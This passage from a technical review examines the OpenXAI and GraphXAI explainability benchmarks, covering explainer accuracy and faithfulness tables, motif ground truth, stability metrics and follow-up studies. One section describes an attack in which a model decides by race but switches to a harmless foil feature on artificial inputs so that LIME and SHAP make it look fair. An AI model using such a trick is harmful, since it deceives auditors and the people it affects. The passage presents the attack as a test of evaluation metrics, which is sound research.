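| Random baseline | 0.148 | 0.075 | 0.579 | 0.638 | 0.920 |
| Grad | 0.193 | 0.194 | 0.392 | 0.498 | 0.806 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.188 | 0.452 | 0.620 | 0.263 |
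| Guided Backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.190 | 0.557 | 0.653 | 0.432 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.545 | 0.672 | 0.727 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.103 | 0.534 | 0.632 | 0.431 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.541 | 0.622 | 0.984 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.165 | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.217 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.383 | 0.254 | 0.344 | 0.745 |

SubgraphX is clearly the most accurate and most faithful explainer here. According to the paper, its explanations were on average 145.95% more accurate and 64.80% less unfaithful than those of the other methods. Its leads are smaller in the table, where its accuracy is 92% above the average of the other seven explainers for the GIN and 141% above it for the GCN, and its unfaithfulness is 50% and 44% lower. Still, an accuracy of 0.324 is modest. An explainer would get that score by returning about half of the correct nodes and an equal number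 of wrong ones.

The random baseline's accuracy is 0.148 for the GIN but only 0.075 for the GCN, which is odd because neither random masks nor the ground truth should depend on the GNN. Three explainers score below the baseline for the GIN and none do for the GCN, but their own scores hardly differ between the two.

The faithfulness ranking also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, Agarwal and colleagues reported an unfaithfulness score of 0.221 for SubgraphX, worse than the random baseline's 0.193, and Grad had the best score, 0.086. The accuracy scores were almost the same as in the final version, so the change probably came from how the team computed unfaithfulness.

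For edge masks, SubgraphX is again the most accurate explainer, at 0.271, but it no longer leads on faithfulness. Its unfaithfulness is 0.548, worse than the 0.419 for random edges. PGExplainer has the lowest unfaithfulness, 0.171, but is less accurate than the random baseline. For feature masks, the best explainer, Grad, has an unfaithfulness of 0.015 and the random baseline has 0.016, a difference no larger than the reported error.

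On the molecules, the most accurate explainer is never the most faithful:

| Dataset | Explainer | Accuracy | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Random baseline | 0.044 | 0.590 |
| MUTAG | GradCAM (most accurate) | 0.085 | 0.672 |
| MUTAG | Integrated Gradients (most faithful) | 0.049 | 0.443 |
| Benzene | Random baseline | 0.108 | 0.513 |
| Benzene | SubgraphX (most accurate) | 0.371 | 0.513 |
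| Benzene | Integrated Gradients (most faithful) | 0.044 | 0.182 |
| Fluoride Carbonyl | Random baseline | 0.087 | 0.440 |
| Fluoride Carbonyl | Grad (most accurate) | 0.132 | 0.210 |
| Fluoride Carbonyl | Integrated Gradients (most faithful) | 0.091 | 0.174 |

In the most striking case, Benzene, SubgraphX is best at finding the rings, but keeping only the atoms it picks preserves the prediction no better than keeping random atoms. The atoms Integrated Gradients picks overlap with the rings less than random atoms do, yet keeping only those atoms changes the prediction much less. Either the GNN relies on something besides the rings, or unfaithfulness is a poor measure of what it relies on.

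There is some evidence for the second possibility. A GNN trained on whole molecules may respond unpredictably to fragments. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) tested the ground-truth explanations themselves with a similar metric, on which 1 is the best score. They scored only about 0.5 on every dataset except Benzene. In MUTAG, the GNN's internal representations of fragments from toxic molecules were closer to those of non-toxic molecules.

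### Does the GNN use the planted motifs?

Agarwal and colleagues state that ShapeGGen's ground truth avoids all three faults. Whether it does depends on what the trained GNN has learned, and planting a motif doesn't force a GNN to use it. A GNN can find the right label in at least two other ways. The informative features are drawn from the label, so a GNN can predict the label partly from them without recognizing any houses. It can also count links, because a node with only one neighbor can't be next to two houses and so always has the label 0.

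The paper gives no accuracy for the trained GNNs, which makes it hard to rule out weak models. In SG-Base, 8,768 of the 13,150 nodes have label 1, so a GNN that always predicted 1 would be right 67% of the time.

Even a highly accurate GNN may not have learned the intended motif. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) examined a GNN that classified graphs by their planted motifs with 99.64% accuracy. For one class, the intended motif was four nodes all linked to each other, but the GNN had learned a looser rule that seven other motifs also satisfied, so it was highly likely to misclassify graphs containing them.

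The scores provide some indirect evidence that the GNNs use the houses. On SG-Base, for both the GIN and the GCN, SubgraphX's node masks overlap most with the houses and also preserve the predictions best, as one would expect if the GNNs relied at least partly on the houses. The feature scores also support this, since keeping only a random quarter of the features barely changed the predictions.

But SubgraphX only considers connected pieces of the graph, and a house is one. Every node in ShapeGGen is next to a house, so returning a node's nearest neighbors might score well. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) lists nearest neighbors among the trivial explanations that a good test should rule out, but the only baseline in GraphXAI's published comparison is the random one.

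A more direct test would be to remove the houses and see whether the predictions change. Amara and colleagues did something similar with other datasets. They removed edges, trained the GNN further on the reduced graphs so that it could adapt, and measured its accuracy. Accuracy fell when they removed the ground-truth edges first and stayed constant when they removed the other edges first. The ground truth therefore contains information that a GNN can use. However, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much on every dataset except Benzene. The further training also changes the GNN, so the result doesn't show what the original GNN relied on.

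*Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, is more lenient and accepts motifs as a reasonable approximation of the ground truth even if GNNs don't capture them perfectly. This seems fair for large differences in score, such as between SubgraphX (0.324) and GNNExplainer (0.102), but is harder to defend for small ones.

The same doubt applies to the fairness results. Agarwal and colleagues flipped the protected feature in SG-Unfair, found that most explanations hardly changed, and concluded that the explainers had failed to capture the unfairness. But the GNN may not have used the protected feature, since the houses still determine the labels. The comparison also includes all eight explainers, so it must use node masks, the only masks that all eight produce. Even if the GNN relied heavily on the protected feature, the same nodes could remain important after the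 flip.

### Homophily, large motifs and the 25% cut-off

Agarwal and colleagues report that explanations were 55.98% more faithful on homophilic graphs than on heterophilic ones. The eight explainers' average unfaithfulness on SG-Base, the homophilic graph, is 0.479 for the GIN. If that is 55.98% lower than the heterophilic average, the heterophilic average would be 1.09, which is impossible because the metric can't exceed 1. If the heterophilic average is instead 55.98% higher than 0.479, it would be 0.75. The percentage is probably out of date, because it already appeared in the earlier version of the paper, where the average on SG-Base was only 0.200.

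They also report that unfaithfulness was 59.98% lower for triangles than for houses, and conclude that explainers fail on large ground-truth explanations. This percentage also comes from the earlier version. The final paper adds an average unfaithfulness of 0.7476 for houses, which would put triangles at about 0.30. But no explainer scores above 0.672 in the published results for node masks on SG-Base, which has houses.

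Besides their motifs, the two graphs differ in class balance. The classes are about equal in size in the triangle graph, while two-thirds of the nodes in the house graph have the label 1. The informative features are also slightly weaker in the triangle graph.

The 25% cut-off matters more. In the triangle graph, each group has about 12 nodes, three of which belong to the motif, so the motifs make up 25% of the graph. In the house graph, five out of 11 nodes belong to the motif, or 45%. An explanation limited to 25% of the nodes can therefore include all the triangle nodes but only about half of the house nodes. If a GNN's prediction depends on the whole house, even a perfect explainer has to leave out nodes that matter, which may change the prediction.

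Accuracy has a similar ceiling. If houses make up 45% of a neighborhood, an explanation that keeps 25% of it can score at most 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. The real ceiling is uncertain because the share varies between neighborhoods. Small motifs also limit the score, because the explanation has to include wrong elements. Amara and colleagues put MUTAG's ground truth at 3.9% of the edges, so an edge mask that kept 25% could score at most about 0.16, even if it included every correct edge. If the ceiling for atoms is similar, GradCAM's score of 0.085 on MUTAG is less poor than it looks.

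Himmelhuber and colleagues tested GNNExplainer with explanations of different sizes. When limited to six edges, the number in a house, its explanations for the node at the top of the house contained 65% of the correct edges, compared with 98% when it was allowed 20 edges. At six edges, 66% of the explanations for these nodes led the GNN to a different prediction from the original. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) found that its score for how well explanations match known motifs in MUTAG rises with explanation size up to roughly the average motif size, then levels off.

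OpenXAI's papers deal with this problem by averaging scores over many values of K. Himmelhuber and colleagues' remedy, which is to try several sizes on separate data and use the best one, would also work for GraphXAI. Until someone repeats the comparison between triangles and houses in one of these ways, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the explainers and how much from the cut-off.

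## How other researchers have used and tested the benchmarks

Later studies have mostly reused parts of OpenXAI and GraphXAI, either a few metrics or a data generator, in their own experiments. One of the first of these studies came from the group that developed OpenXAI.

### Language models as explainers

In *In-Context Explainers*, first titled "Are Large Language Models Post Hoc Explainers?", Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 could explain a model's predictions in place of LIME or SHAP. All but Kroeger are also authors of a version of OpenXAI. They used four of the benchmark's metrics (FA, RA, PGI and PGU) and its default settings for the standard explainers, but trained their own models and averaged the scores over only the top one to three features.

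In their first approach, they gave GPT-4 a list of 16 small changes to an input and the resulting changes in the model's prediction, and asked it to rank the features. A more detailed prompt told GPT-4 to rate each feature from 0 to 100 and build the ranking one feature at a time. This prompt raised FA by 6.89% and RA by 16.43% for logistic regression.

GPT-4's explanations were about as faithful as LIME's when both methods had only 16 altered copies. For neural networks on two of the larger datasets, GPT-4's explanations had 50.13% lower PGU and 144.82% higher PGI than SHAP, Gradient x Input and the random baseline. But this comparison includes the random baseline and leaves out the strongest explainers. It also puts SHAP and Gradient x Input at a disadvantage, because they measure a feature's contribution, while PGI and PGU measure the effect of small changes. GPT-4's prompt consisted of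 small changes, so its task was closer to what PGI and PGU measure.

Kroeger and colleagues showed GPT-4 examples of inputs with explanations from an existing explainer, then asked it to explain a new input. Four examples were enough for GPT-4 to score about as well as the explainer it was imitating. For logistic regression, however, the task can be trivial, because Vanilla Gradients ranks the features in the same order for every input and GPT-4 only has to copy that ranking from the prompt. An explainer that repeated one of the examples would be a useful baseline.

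GPT-4 also gave no usable answer for 18% of the logistic regression inputs on Adult Income with the simpler prompt. The study's main results are for GPT-4, and a newer version of GPT-4 did better on most metrics, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Can PGI and PGU spot a false explanation?

Researchers have also used PGI and PGU beyond tabular data. For example, *Explaining Human Activity Recognition with SHAP* (2024) applies them to a model that recognizes activities from points on a person's body. A separate question is whether high scores on these metrics identify good explanations.

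Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. They did not help build OpenXAI, and they used much more of it than Kroeger and colleagues did: four of its datasets, both kinds of model, all six explainers, the random baseline and all eight faithfulness metrics. They found that PGI and PGU ranked the random baseline "particularly well," which suggests that these two metrics are unreliable.

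This finding may depend on the code version, which they don't give. In OpenXAI's 2022 results for logistic regression on COMPAS, the random baseline did have a better PGU than LIME, but in the 2024 revision it had the worst PGU of all.

Their second test doesn't have this problem. It uses an attack from a 2019 paper by Dylan Slack and colleagues, including Lakkaraju, who also worked on OpenXAI. The attacker builds a model that decides real cases entirely by a protected feature, such as race, but switches to a harmless "foil" feature when an input looks artificial. LIME and SHAP rely on artificial inputs, so they report that the model uses the foil, which makes the model look fair.

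Rawal and colleagues wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected feature as most important and others naming the foil, and checked which ones each metric scored higher. They also tested their own metric, AXE, which finds the real data points closest to the input on the explanation's top-ranked features alone. The explanation gets a high score if the model's predictions for those points usually match its prediction for the input.

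These are the scores for the six models with a single foil. Higher is better for PGI and AXE, and lower is better for PGU. Communities and Crime is a criminal-justice dataset that isn't part of OpenXAI.

| Dataset | Explainer that the model fools | PGI, protected / foil | PGU, protected / foil | AXE, protected / foil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | LIME | 0.032 / 0.148 | 0.486 / 0.536 | 1.000 / 0.680 |
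| German Credit | SHAP | 0.037 / 0 | 0.475 / 0.529 | 0.990 / 0.690 |
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.006 / 0 | 0.481 / 0.479 | 0.992 / 0.739 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 0.006 / 0.035 | 0.091 / 0.077 | 0.968 / 0.761 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.103 / 0 | 0.479 / 0.460 | 1.000 / 0.765 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.089 / 0.006 | 0.446 / 0.429 | 0.985 / 0.765 |

When four more models with two foils each are included, PGI failed to rank the true explanation as better in 3 of 10 cases, PGU in 7, and AXE in none. In all of PGU's failures the gap was less than 0.02, so it mostly didn't distinguish between the two explanations. PGI's failures were clearer. For the first model in the table, it scored the false explanation more than four times as high as the true one.

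PGI's result was correct in a sense, because that model does respond to the foil when noise makes the input look artificial. But a rejected applicant wants to know how the model treats real applications, and for those it used only the protected feature.

The test was also favorable to AXE, because the foils were poor predictors of the models' outputs. If a lender's model used only an applicant's postcode, and income closely tracked postcode, applicants with similar incomes would get similar predictions. AXE would then give a high score to an explanation that wrongly named income. AXE also ignores signs, so it can't detect when an explanation gives the wrong direction for a feature's effect.

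Rawal and colleagues also tried a model with a sharp cut-off. It predicts 1 if the first feature is above 0 and ignores the second feature. The input to be explained has the value 2 for both features. The right and the wrong explanation both got a PGI score of 0 until the noise was wide enough to cross the cut-off, and by then the noisy copies were less likely to resemble real data. This is an extreme case because the model outputs only 0 or 1. OpenXAI's models output probabilities, which usually shift a little even far from a cut-off.

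They argue on theoretical grounds that metrics like PGI inherently favor explainers like LIME. The proof covers metrics that compare the actual change in a model's output with the change the explanation predicts. An explainer can get the best possible score on such a metric by directly minimizing the difference between the two, which is roughly what LIME does. PGI uses only the list of top features, not the predicted change, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it. But the conclusion roughly holds for logistic regression, where PGI favors explainers that rank features by their coefficients.

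### Objections to the coefficients

The same group also objects to using a logistic regression's coefficients as ground truth. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) considers models that make similar predictions in different ways. OpenXAI's six agreement metrics use only ranks and signs, so they give any explanation the same score for a model with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 as for one with 0.5 and 0.3. The 2025 paper gives a starker example, in which the metrics treat coefficients of 0.99 and 0.01 as equivalent to 0.99 and 0.98, even though the second feature hardly matters in one model and matters almost as much as the first feature in the other.

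Using only the ranking of features in an explanation loses information, but this was a deliberate choice to avoid comparing values from different explainers. AXE also uses only the ranking.

Their more serious objection is that the coefficients are the same for every applicant, so the benchmark rewards explainers for giving everyone the same explanation, even if one applicant has a very low income and another a large debt.

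Perhaps no single metric can settle such disputes. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, count PGI among several competing measures of faithfulness. They prove that any two of three other measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the term "faithfulness" doesn't specify what an explanation claims about the model or which inputs are relevant to that claim, so the metric has to be chosen according to the explanation's purpose. For example, American lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. PGI measures how the prediction responds to small random changes, so using it for this purpose would require an argument that this response is what counts as a reason under the law.

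### Three stability metrics or one?

Researchers have also used OpenXAI's stability metrics to test new explainers. *T-Explainer* (2024), which introduces a gradient-based explainer, reports RIS and ROS for neural networks trained on HELOC and on HIGGS, a dataset that isn't in OpenXAI. On HELOC, only T-Explainer, Integrated Gradients and LIME had a mean RIS below 10. T-Explainer came second on ROS.

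A larger comparison raises a question about the metrics themselves. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) ranks 17 explainers on many metrics, including RIS, ROS, RRS and two older measures of stability. The local Lipschitz estimate is the ratio that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed, and max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. These are some of the ranks, where 1 is the most stable:

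| Explainer | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | RIS | ROS | RRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Gradient x Input | 5 | 4 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Vanilla Gradients | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GradCAM | 8 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| LIME | 16 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

RIS, ROS and RRS rank the explainers almost identically, probably because of how they are calculated. Each divides the change in the explanation by a change that doesn't depend on the explainer. Within each metric, all explainers therefore have the same denominator for a given input and noisy copy, and their scores differ only in how much the explanation changes. The three metrics can still differ in which noisy copy gives the worst case, but researchers who use all three to rank explainers are close to counting one metric three times.

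The older measures rank explainers quite differently from the relative metrics. Integrated Gradients is first on both older measures but 11th or 12th on the relative metrics. This is likely because the older measures use absolute changes, so an explainer whose attributions are small looks stable. If so, the relative metrics are an improvement, as intended.

RIS also mixes sensitivity to the input with variation between runs, which is why explainers that rely on random sampling did badly in the 2024 revision. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* measures only the variation between runs. The researchers ran each explainer 50 times on the same input and checked how many of the top features stayed clearly apart in the ranking. With a random forest, SHAP did at least as well as LIME for every input on two datasets, and for 74% and 96% of inputs on the other two. On the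 first two datasets, SHAP's numbers were nearly identical across runs because it drew enough samples. Variation between runs therefore depends partly on settings, and a poor RIS for SHAP may mean only that it needed more samples.

Researchers can also check a stability metric on explanations whose stability is known. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) proposes two such tests and applies them to max-sensitivity and a related measure that uses the average change. In one test, both the explanations and the model's outputs are random, and a metric passes only if its score indicates complete instability. RIS could not pass the test in that form because RIS scores have no upper limit, so no score means "completely unstable." The random baseline's score can't serve as that limit either, since SmoothGrad did far worse than the baseline for the neural network on SynthGauss.

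The amount of computation required is a further obstacle outside tabular data. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that metrics such as RIS need a new explanation for every noisy copy. For 100 images with 50 copies each, an explainer that takes 200 steps has to run the model a million times. OpenXAI's models are small enough to make this practical, even though its 2024 settings require about 100,000 explanations per explainer and model.

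Some papers cite OpenXAI without using it. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), for example, recommends that OpenXAI and similar benchmarks report how much a model's stability score varies across explainers.

### Scores from different toolkits

Le, Nauta and colleagues examined 17 toolkits that can evaluate explanations in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, a survey presented at the IJCAI conference in 2023. Only five came with ground-truth explanations, including OpenXAI and GraphXAI, and GraphXAI was the only toolkit for graphs.

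Le and colleagues compared toolkits by calculating infidelity, a metric of how badly an explanation predicts changes in the model's output, for one image of a handwritten digit. For Integrated Gradients, the score was 1.21 with the original code, 2.36 with InterpretDL, 5,735 with Captum and 24,780 with Quantus. They attribute the differences to the toolkits' default ways of disturbing the image, and they advise against comparing scores across toolkits.

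All four versions ranked the three explainers in the same order. With one image and three explainers, this is weak evidence that rankings carry over, and the test didn't include OpenXAI or GraphXAI. OpenXAI's history is less encouraging, since SmoothGrad went from one of the best explainers to one of the worst between two versions of the toolkit. Reporting the toolkit's version and settings, as the survey advises, would have made the random baseline's good scores in Rawal and colleagues' study much easier to interpret.

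The survey also classifies metrics by what they measure. It puts GraphXAI's accuracy score under agreement with domain knowledge rather than correctness, the survey's term for faithfulness to the model. This is consistent with the doubt about whether GraphXAI's networks use the planted motifs.

### Reusing ShapeGGen

Other researchers have used ShapeGGen, GraphXAI's dataset generator, to test new explainers. *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adapts Integrated Gradients to graphs and compares the new version with the original on four ShapeGGen datasets. The new version did better on both fidelity and the Jaccard index, which GraphXAI also uses to measure accuracy.

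The study varied the homophily setting of the ShapeGGen generator and described a value of −1 as linking nodes with dissimilar features and labels. But this setting changes only the features, so the experiment can't show how well the explainer would work on a graph whose links mostly join nodes with different labels.

*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) compares explainers that look for small changes to a graph that would alter the prediction, and finds that none was consistently the best. GraphXAI's published comparison did not cover this kind of explanation. The study cites the GraphXAI paper and still calls for more standardized benchmarks.

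### Evaluating graph explanations without ground truth

Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, avoid using ground truth in *Measuring What Matters*. They argue that an explanation should reflect the model, which may have learned patterns that differ from the ones people planted or labeled. They also note that a company's own data comes with no correct explanations to compare against.

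Their main measure of faithfulness is called pertinence. To score an explanation of edges, they remove edges from the graph one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and record the model's output after each step. They then repeat this in many random orders. Pertinence is the share of steps at which the explanation's order has lowered the output more than a random order has. A useless explanation should score about 0.5. For explanations of features, they replace feature values with those from a typical example of another class.

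GraphXAI's unfaithfulness metric doesn't need ground truth either. The main advance of pertinence is that its score includes a comparison with random explanations. Nerini and colleagues also count how many changes it takes to flip the prediction, up to 100, and check whether an explainer produces the same explanation when run twice.

They tested eight explainers on ten tasks and produced about two million explanations. These are some of the results for classifying nodes:

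| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Feature changes needed to flip the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input x Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 |
| Saliency | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 |

GNNExplainer was good at finding important features but hardly better than chance at finding important edges. GraphMask, a method that learns which edges a network can do without, scored below 0.5 on edges. This doesn't necessarily mean it was worse than random, because ties count against the explanation. Nerini and colleagues recommend Input x Gradient for most tasks because Integrated Gradients was only slightly better at best and took about 100 times as long.

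Input x Gradient, which OpenXAI calls Gradient x Input, did worse than plain gradients on OpenXAI's logistic regressions. Here it easily beats Saliency, which is based on plain gradients. The results probably differ because the two tests change features by different amounts. OpenXAI adds a little noise to a feature, and the gradient predicts the effect of that well. Replacing a feature's whole value is a larger change, and its effect also depends on the original value, which Input x Gradient takes into account. Neither result shows that one explainer is better in general.

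A network may respond unpredictably to a graph with parts missing, which weakens both pertinence and GraphXAI's unfaithfulness metric. The comparison with random orders reduces this problem, because random removals damage the graph too, but doesn't eliminate it.

The study can't confirm or refute GraphXAI's main result, that SubgraphX outperformed the other explainers on ShapeGGen's graphs. Nerini and colleagues required every explainer to have an open-source license, handle both classification and regression, and score both features and edges, which excluded SubgraphX and PGExplainer. Their own library is proprietary, with only selected pieces of code available on request, so other researchers can't easily use it to test the two excluded explainers.
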